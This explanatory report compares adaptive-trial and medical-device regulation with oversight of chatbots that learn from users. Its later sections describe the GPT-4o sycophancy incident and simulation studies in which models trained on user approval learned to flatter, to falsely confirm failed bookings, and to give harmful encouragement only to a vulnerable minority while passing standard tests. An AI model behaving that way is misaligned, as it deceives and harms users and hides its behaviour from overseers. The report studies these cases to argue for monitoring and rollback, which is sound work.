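The main US document is the FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), which is final but not binding. It covers trials that change in response to their own results, if the investigators planned the changes before anyone compared the groups. The FDA expects these trials to keep the chance of a false conclusion low, estimate the drug's effect reliably, fix the rules in advance, and hide interim results from the people running the trial.

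The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, is writing an international equivalent. The draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), focuses on confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a drug works. ICH adds that an adaptive trial should not replace earlier research, such as a proper comparison of doses.

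E20 was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists the guidelines on which ICH reported progress in June, and E20 is not among them. ICH's November announcement was about its adoption of a guideline on how long drugs keep, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. Until ICH completes E20, regional guidance such as the FDA's remains valid.

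### The cost of looking twice

Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Checking the results more than once raises that chance unless the investigators demand stronger evidence at each check. The table shows a trial that tests for benefit halfway through and again at the end.

| Rule | Threshold at halfway | Threshold at the end | Chance that a useless drug passes |
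|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.025 | 0.025 | about 4.2% |
| Pocock | 0.0147 | 0.0147 | 2.5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0026 | 0.0240 | 2.5% |

The thresholds are one-sided P values. The O'Brien–Fleming rule stops a trial early only for very strong results, so the threshold for the final test barely changes. The FDA calculates that one check halfway through a trial under this rule reduces the average trial size by about 15% if the drug works as well as hoped. Early stopping alone could therefore account for much of the saving in Wilson and colleagues' review.

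Stopping a trial early also means fewer people have taken the drug, so rare harms are harder to rule out. If none of 1,000 people experience a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the trial stops after 500. Both regulators therefore restrict how early a trial may stop for success, particularly in vaccine trials, where healthy people bear the risk. One rotavirus vaccine trial could enrol up to 100,000 infants to measure the risk of a rare bowel obstruction.

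### What regulators think of shifting the odds

The FDA neither encourages nor discourages response-adaptive randomization. It sets out the arguments on both sides, including Hey and Kimmelman's, and concludes that the method does not generally increase false positives if the analysis accounts for the design. It adds that the method works best when outcomes appear quickly.

ICH is more wary, mainly because of the distortion from time trends described earlier. It also warns that an algorithm based on effectiveness alone may assign too few patients to a slightly weaker drug with far fewer side effects. That drug might be the better choice overall, but the trial could no longer show it.

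ICH suggests changing the odds only once or a few times and combining the results of each stage with weights chosen in advance. For two stages of equal planned size, the combined test statistic is

*Z* = (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)/√2,

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ measure the difference between the treatments within each stage. If the drug is useless, *Z*₂ has the same distribution whatever odds the algorithm chose after the first stage, so neither the shift nor a change in patients between the stages can inflate the error rate. Stage results of 1.2 and 1.9 would give 2.19, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96, although neither stage passes it alone.

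This protection can come with only a small loss of information. In the earlier example of a time trend, the trial yields 19% less information with fixed weights than with an even split throughout, and 18% less with the best possible weights, so almost all the loss comes from the uneven split itself. The method is harder to apply to an algorithm that updates every day, because each stage would then contain only a few patients.

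ICH discourages assignment rules without randomness, such as giving the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure, because anyone who knows the last result can predict the next assignment. The upper confidence bound algorithm planned for Vibe Up, the trial with distressed students, would face the same objection in a confirmatory drug trial. The urn in the Michigan ECMO trial would avoid this objection because it always drew at random, but the trial had only one control patient, which would hardly have met either regulator's standard for a reliable estimate.

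### Simulating a useless drug

For complex designs, no formula gives the chance of a false positive, so companies simulate the trial many times, assuming the drug has no effect. The FDA suggests 100,000 simulated trials per scenario, which is enough to estimate a 2.5% false positive rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. It also asks for the code and random seeds so its reviewers can check the results.

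The choice of scenarios to simulate matters more than the number of simulation runs. The FDA gives the example of a cancer in which doctors expect at least 75% of untreated patients to die within two years. A company might simulate death rates from 75% to 99% and find that the error rate stays below 2.5% throughout. If only half of the control patients die in the real trial, the simulations don't cover that death rate, and the company has to run more.

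ICH also wants every set of simulations to include a simple design as a benchmark, such as a trial with fixed randomization odds. App developers could adopt both practices. The MiWaves and Oralytics simulations left out messages that do immediate harm, which a reviewer would have noticed by asking for the full plausible range of effects.

### Bayesian designs and shared protocols

I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP based their decisions on Bayesian probabilities. In 2019, the FDA applied the same general principles to such trials, but accepted that the false-positive rate is less informative when a trial uses a prior based on outside evidence. Suppose earlier studies put the chance that a drug helps at 90% and are given a quarter of the new trial's weight. If the trial declares success at a posterior probability of 97.5%, an ineffective drug will pass about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the trial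 ignores the earlier studies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the earlier studies, which the error rate doesn't measure.

The FDA published a separate draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026. *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (Clinical Leader, 2026) features a column that calls the draft "a major validation of statistical innovation". The draft may make companies more willing to propose Bayesian designs.

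The 2019 guidance recommends extensive discussion with the FDA for platform trials, because these trials can involve several companies, complex changes and no fixed end date. In 2023, the FDA also issued draft guidance on master protocols, the shared rules for such trials. RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials* reports that the revised draft covers trials of one drug in several diseases.

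### Who may see the results

The FDA and ICH both want comparative interim results to go only to people independent of the trial's management. The FDA allows either the data monitoring board or a separate committee to carry out the planned adaptations. It asks for a written plan that lists who will see which results, when, and what they may pass on. ICH recommends that outside statisticians prepare the analyses, and that the company follow the board's recommendations without seeing the data behind them.

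The assignment odds can reveal the results. Both regulators mention a coarse assignment rule as one remedy. For example, a trial might allow only two splits, 50 to 50 and 67 to 33. An investigator who learned that the odds had shifted would know that one drug had passed a threshold, but not by how much.

Another remedy is to keep the exact rule out of the main protocol and put it in a confidential document for the board. This protects the trial, but an ethics committee cannot judge the most extreme treatment a rule allows without seeing the rule, so it should get the confidential document too.

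A board can still protect patients when the rule is fixed in advance. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the board departs from the planned adaptation, for example because a higher dose is unexpectedly harmful. Some methods lack this flexibility. If the analysis assumes that the trial will stop once the drug looks very unlikely to work, and the company continues anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as a failure whatever the final result. An algorithm that assigns patients should therefore come with an analysis that remains valid if someone overrides the algorithm.

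### Objections from companies and trial sites

Drug companies and European industry groups praised the ICH E20 guideline overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). ICH asks for a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, which in effect makes the conventional trial the default, contrary to what Baas and colleagues recommend.

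The objection is strongest for simple adaptations. ICH says that a carefully planned early check, with a monitoring board, may add very little uncertainty, so a short justification should be enough. The extra burden is easier to defend for response-adaptive randomization with two treatments, which often reduces statistical power and is vulnerable to time trends.

The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* lists other requests, including explicit recognition of platform trials and more worked examples. Industry and patient groups also asked the FDA to change its revised draft guidance on master protocols. RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance* reports that two industry groups wanted closer alignment with other countries' regulators, and that a group representing trial sites doubted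 whether the guidance was practical for the staff who run trials day to day.

### When a health app counts as a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Since 2016, the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk products that fall between these two categories, under a general wellness policy it last revised in January 2026. These products may mention a disease, but only to make a widely accepted point about how healthy habits affect it.

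| What the maker says the app does | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Prompts people to walk more | Not a device |
| Prompts people to walk more, which may help lower the risk of high blood pressure | Wellness product that the FDA leaves alone if the risk is low |
| Treats high blood pressure by prompting people to walk | Device |
| Calculates insulin doses | Device that needs FDA review |

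The first three apps could run the same algorithm. Their status depends on the maker's claims and the risk to users, not on whether the software learns. Google's PEARL nudges most likely belong in the first row. The FDA has also said it does not intend to enforce device rules against some low-risk apps for patients, including those that send motivational messages to people recovering from addiction. An app like MiWaves could therefore reach the market without FDA review, depending on its claims, even though its users are more vulnerable than most people who want to walk more.

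This approach spares harmless products an expensive review. Its weakness is that regulators judge risk mainly by the harm one message could do, while much of the risk from an adaptive app comes from what it learns to do over months.

### A plan for changes that nobody has made yet

The maker of an authorized device normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Getting permission each time is impractical for software that improves every few weeks. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, divides each plan into three parts.

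Suppose a company sells an app that treats high blood pressure by reminding people to take their pills. The app learns when each person responds to reminders. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it could contain for the reminder app |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | New estimates of when reminders work and one new input, the phone's step count. The limit of three reminders a day, the ban on reminders while driving and the intended patients all stay the same. |
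| Method for making and testing changes | Which users' data the company will use, how it will retrain the model, and what a new version must achieve before release. For example, the share of doses taken may not fall by more than two percentage points overall or in people over 75. The company releases each version to 5% of users first and can restore the old one. |
| Assessment of the effects | Too many reminders may lead people to ignore them, and a late reminder may lead someone to take a second dose. The plan explains how the limits and tests reduce these risks, including when several changes take effect together. |

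The FDA expects a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and those changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use. If the company wanted its app to start recommending different doses, it would need a new application.

### Updates for each user

The simplest plan covers new versions that the company tests before releasing them to everyone. The FDA's guidance also allows automatic updates and changes that differ between patients or hospitals, so it does not in principle exclude an algorithm that updates itself for each user.

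It is much harder to test, though. If the reminder app has 50,000 users and learns every night, it produces 50,000 new sets of estimates by morning. Nobody can examine them before the first reminder goes out, so the company would have to test the learning procedure instead. It could feed the algorithm missing, false and extreme data, confirm that the limits hold in every case, and have the software return to a fixed schedule when a user's estimates leave a tested range. The HeartSteps and Oralytics teams used the same limits and fallback methods, but here the regulator would have agreed to them.

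A maker may also be able to present the learning procedure as part of the original device, so that each new estimate is the device working as authorized rather than a change to it. One precedent is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin pump the FDA cleared in May 2023. Its software starts from a person's body weight and then keeps adjusting insulin doses to their glucose readings. Its developers had compared the whole adaptive system with usual insulin treatment in a randomized trial of more than 300 people.

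Whether the iLet counts as a continuously learning device depends on the definition. It adapts to each user separately, using a fixed procedure. The AI devices the FDA had authorized by 2019 typically had "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A device that retrained a shared model on all its users' data, with no check by the maker, would pose a wider risk than the iLet, because one bad update could affect every user.

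### European rules for systems that learn after sale

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also excludes software for general wellbeing. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products. The maker must return to the notified body before making a substantial change.

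The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes most AI devices that need a notified body's approval. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. This rule is close to the American change control plan, and the reminder app could use much of the same material in both places.

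The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences the data it later learns from. If the reminder app wrongly estimated that reminders don't help people who work at night, it would stop sending them reminders and never collect the data that could correct the mistake. Probability clipping would keep some reminders going to these users, so it could help a company meet this requirement.

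The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. Either way, the rules do not yet apply to devices on sale in December 2026. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban also covers wellness apps, but an ordinary walking prompt falls far short of its threshold.

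### What drug and device reviewers each leave out

| | Adaptive drug trial | Learning device with a change plan | Wellness app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator reviews | Rule for adapting, analysis, access to results | Intended use, planned changes, tests for each change | Usually nothing |
| How long the algorithm adapts | Until the trial ends | As long as people use it | As long as people use it |
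| Who sees results by group while it runs | Independent board or committee | The maker | The maker |
| Who can stop it | Sponsor, board, ethics committee, regulator | Maker, regulator | Maker |

Drug regulators focus on whether the final conclusion is true. An algorithm can meet their standards for error rates and still assign many patients to the worse treatment, as long as the analysis accounts for it. The ethics committee and the monitoring board set most of the limits on that kind of harm.

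Device regulators pay more attention to what the software does to each user, but no independent board routinely monitors a learning device after sale. Makers must report serious injuries their devices may have caused, but a reminder app that slowly becomes less useful would not lead to such a report, because missed pills rarely cause a stroke that anyone could trace to the app.

Neither drug review nor device review necessarily establishes that a learning algorithm is better than a fixed rule. A drug company has to show that its drug works, however it assigned patients to treatments. A device maker has to show that its device is safe and effective, but may do so by comparing it with no app. As in the REINFORCE trial, that comparison doesn't test learning against a fixed rule.

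A change control plan can also permit a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose users of the reminder app take 80% of their doses at first, and the plan allows each new version to be up to two percentage points worse than the last. After eight quarterly releases, the figure could fall to 64% without any version failing its test. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the regulator originally reviewed, and the company should keep a small group of users on that version to make the comparison possible.

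## Applying these safeguards to AI systems that learn from their users

Chatbots, AI companions and AI coaches run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. They adapt to people in two ways. The company periodically trains a new version, partly on users' reactions, and releases it to everyone. Between releases the model stays the same, but it can tailor its replies to the current conversation and to stored notes about the user, known as memory. The first resembles the pooled learning in Oralytics, and the second resembles HeartSteps V2's separate learning for each person. (Comparisons between chatbots and the earlier trials are the author's own unless credited to a source.)

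Gazi and colleagues describe a similar cycle in learning systems generally. People analyse the data from one deployment, revise the algorithm and deploy it again. For a chatbot, the best time for oversight is between versions, because testers can examine a new version before millions of people use it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the replies also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

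OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

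| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including chat and personality | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Internal expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured user approval, which the training had also rewarded, so the test could hardly show that rewarding approval was the problem.

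The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give expert testers' judgments more weight, add an opt-in testing phase, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and base training more on long-term satisfaction. These changes don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

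### What models learn from approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations how training on approval could go wrong. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, until the ratings stopped improving.

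| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Falsely confirm the booking, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

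The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify those users from cues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not mention that they were gullible.

This pattern is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from those users. This model also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

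Two remedies had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety training examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk people out of booking instead.

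The experiments show what approval training can do, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), which cites this work, addresses how to measure and detect manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities.

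*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

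Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harms that users notice, but not harms they mistake for help. The study was observational, so it cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Personalization could make this worse. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure partly by giving users more control over the chatbot's personality. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning from each person separately, but warns that a model that knows someone's emotional weaknesses in detail could tailor its persuasion to them.

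*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of training companions for engagement, covering 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found predicted user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Instead, the main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. As in the MiWaves cannabis app, engagement was a proxy for benefit. The measures the team lists cover engagement, style, safety and refusals, but not whether people were better off.

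### Language models that write health messages

Some health researchers have let a language model write messages while limiting its choices. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) report on the same 28-day trial with 54 people, mostly young adults at universities. Each day, participants answered questions about their mood and motivation, wrote a short reflection and received one message encouraging exercise, produced by one of five methods chosen at random.

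All five methods used the same four approved techniques: tracking one's own activity, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the drawbacks of inactivity, and comparing oneself with other people.

| Method | What chose the technique | Wording | Average helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Psychologists' template | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Thompson sampling | Psychologists' template | 2.76 |
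| Language model | Language model | Adapted by the model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages | Language model | Adapted by the model | 3.89 |
| Bandit with language model | Thompson sampling | Adapted by the model | 3.79 |

People rated messages as clearly more helpful when the messages responded to what they had written, and it made no detectable difference whether the bandit or the language model chose the technique. But helpfulness ratings are the kind of signal that misled OpenAI, and any changes in longer-term motivation were small and uncertain.

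The researchers had approved the techniques but not the final wording. In the published algorithms, the app delivers each message the model generates without any check. Approved wording can also fail. One participant who wrote about the death of a close relative got a generic reply, probably one of the templates.

Song and colleagues summarize other projects that use language models. In one, ChatGPT drafted 13 lessons for parents, which experts still had to review. In another, a bandit suggested options and a language model filtered them according to the user's stated preferences. A third team used GPT-4 to decide when to send messages to heart patients and to write them, but tested it only on invented patients. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* reports that raters found these messages more engaging than human-written ones.

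*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a prototype with the strictest division of labour. A learning algorithm chooses among five treatments, and fixed rules check the choice against the patient's vital signs and known drug conflicts. If a check fails, the system switches to a conservative option. It consults an expert when its estimates are too uncertain. A language model only explains and documents the decisions. The team has tested the system only on simulated patients.

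Evidence on health outcomes is limited. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a 2025 pilot trial with 36 patients in which the group with a chatbot was more active than the control group. In *The AI recommendation paradox*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies of exercise advice and found that plans from language models did worse than experts' plans in five of six direct comparisons. They also found serious safety flaws. Their search ended in June 2025, so the review is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

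### Limits on what a model can say

HeartSteps could send a prompt or nothing, and PEARL's algorithm had 12 options. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to these fixed sets of options is a list of approved techniques or sources. *Creating customized chatbots with ChatGPT to promote physical activity* (O'Malley, Halley and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that retrieve passages from curated guidelines and base their replies on them. Restricting a model's techniques or sources does not limit the wording of its replies. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point in a 50-word reply, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible replies, too many for anyone to approve.

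Developers can filter replies as the model produces them. Meta's system, for example, rejects any that it classifies as unsafe. But a filter that examines one reply at a time may pass a hundred slightly flattering replies that together convince someone of a delusion. A coach that advises on medication would be safer if the model could choose only from text that clinicians have approved, even if users found it less helpful.

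Availability rules transfer well to messages an app sends unprompted, such as a companion's late-night greeting, but work badly when the user starts the conversation. HeartSteps could safely send nothing to someone who was driving, but a chatbot that goes silent when someone mentions suicide could do harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come first in a crisis. A better rule would be to give people in crisis a tested response and keep them out of experiments with new versions.

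This rule depends on detecting a crisis. About one in 300 conversations in the Claude study showed severe vulnerability. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in 3,000 conversations it would flag nine correctly and about 30 wrongly. That many false flags is acceptable if a flag leads to a more careful reply, but not if it ends the conversation.

Probability bounds are the hardest of these limits to transfer. A minimum probability of 0.1 can apply to at most ten options, and a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible replies. Song and colleagues' combined method offers a partial solution. A bandit that chooses among four techniques could keep the probability of each between 0.1 and 0.7, but those bounds would not cover the wording of the replies.

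Developers can also limit how far training moves a model. The formula that Nie and colleagues use stops rewarding a step once it has raised a reply's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20% per step, ten steps could still make a reply about six times as likely. The formula also penalizes distance from a reference model, but the reference is an average that includes later versions, so it moves too. The model can therefore drift slowly, as it can under a change control plan that compares each version only with the previous one.

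Meta's team adopted another limit after version 12 failed. The team's reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, favoured the new version's replies 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep the rate at which the reward model favours a new version below 65%. This prevents training from exploiting errors in the reward model, but the limit is meant to protect engagement rather than users.

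### Limits on how a model changes

Oralytics subtracted points for prompts that were likely to annoy people. A chatbot's developer could also subtract points for flattery or for encouraging dependence, if someone can measure them. In mobile health, outcomes such as steps and brushing time can be measured. But people use the same chatbot for programming, recipes and grief, and there is no agreed measure of benefit across all of these uses.

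Sharma and colleagues propose rewarding replies that leave people better able to judge and act for themselves. They tested an existing preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

Removing the reward for a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. Nie and colleagues hid emojis from their reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might persist in the same way.

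Specifying updates in advance is more feasible. A company could commit to its data sources, reward signals and release tests before training begins, much as medical device makers do in a change control plan. But knowing how a model will be trained isn't enough to predict how it will behave. Each of the GPT-4o changes looked beneficial on its own, but the combination failed. The plan would therefore have to require tests of the exact version the company intends to release, with pass marks set before anyone sees the results. OpenAI had no agreed pass mark for sycophancy, which made it easier to let good A/B results outweigh the testers' doubts.

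Of these safeguards, falling back to a known version transfers best. OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day and used the change to the system prompt as a quick temporary fix. But a rollback replaces only the model. Notes and conversations from the faulty version may remain, and they could keep influencing replies because models copy the style of earlier messages. It also can't undo decisions people made on bad advice. A company should therefore be able to exclude the affected conversations from memory and future training, and to contact users who may have received dangerous advice.

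### Monitoring and stopping a release

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to a monitoring board, but they worked for the company, which overruled their doubts. An independent board would need access to far more private conversations than people could read. One option is the system Sharma and colleagues used, which summarizes groups of conversations without showing researchers the originals, although its classifiers make mistakes.

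The board would also need the developer's cooperation. Williams and colleagues point out that only those who train a model can check how it behaves in the kinds of conversations used in training, where targeted harm is most likely to show up. Outsiders can run their own experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measured the model's use of manipulative tactics and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. The board could require such an experiment before a major release.

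A stopping rule could require rolling back an update if a certain kind of harm becomes, for example, 20% more common. The rule should specify the size of the increase rather than rely on statistical significance alone. If five million people used each version, a rise from 0.100% to 0.104% would be statistically significant, but it might not justify withdrawing an update that helps many others.

Harms that appear late are a greater problem. Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether an AI companion leaves people lonelier after six months. A company could keep a randomly chosen group on the older version for longer, then survey that group and the users of the new version. This would delay improvements for some people, as a control group does in any trial.

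### Too slow for software, or more necessary at scale

None of these sources argues in full for or against medical-style oversight of chatbots, but they contain evidence relevant to both positions. One objection is that such oversight would be too slow and costly for general software. Meta deployed eight versions of its companion model in about nine months. Testing them one after another in eight-week trials would have taken almost 15 months, while users put up with the faults of older versions. Most conversations also carry little risk. OpenAI says that tests can't predict every problem and that real-world use helps to reveal them, which favours correcting problems quickly over a lengthy approval process.

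The opposing argument is that one mistake now reaches a huge number of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a serious harm to one in 10,000 would have affected 50,000 people. OpenAI concludes that no launch is "small", and that it has a responsibility to adjust when so many people depend on a single system for guidance.

A large user base makes some kinds of oversight easier. Suppose a severe harm occurs in 0.10% of conversations and a new version raises this to 0.12%. A randomized comparison would need about 430,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At one conversation per person, that is fewer than one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users for each version, and the comparison could finish within days. AI companions and coaches for people with serious health problems also need longer trials, because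 their worst effects may take months to appear. For a general chatbot, a staged release with a limit on harm would be a small burden by comparison. It might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before the update reached everyone, if OpenAI had been measuring it.
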